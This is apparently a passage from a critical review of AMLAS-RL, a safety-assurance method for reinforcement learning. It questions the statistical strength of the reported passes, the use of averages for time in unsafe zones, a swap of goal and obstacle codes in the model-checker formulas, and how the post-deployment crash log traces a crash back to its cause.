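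The evidence for the passes is weaker than it looks. With 1,000 trials, a measured success rate of 60.2% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission, but the table gives only averages, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even with an average of 15.5. The formulas for the model checker also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a printing error, since the reported results are plausible, but a model checker would have verified the wrong formula without flagging the error.

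AMLAS-RL also changes what engineers record after deployment. The original guidance includes a log of the model's erroneous outputs, and Imrie and colleagues extend this log to sequences of states. In their example, however, the team uses the log to find the "immediate state-action pair" that led to a crash, although the decision that needs correcting may have come much earlier.
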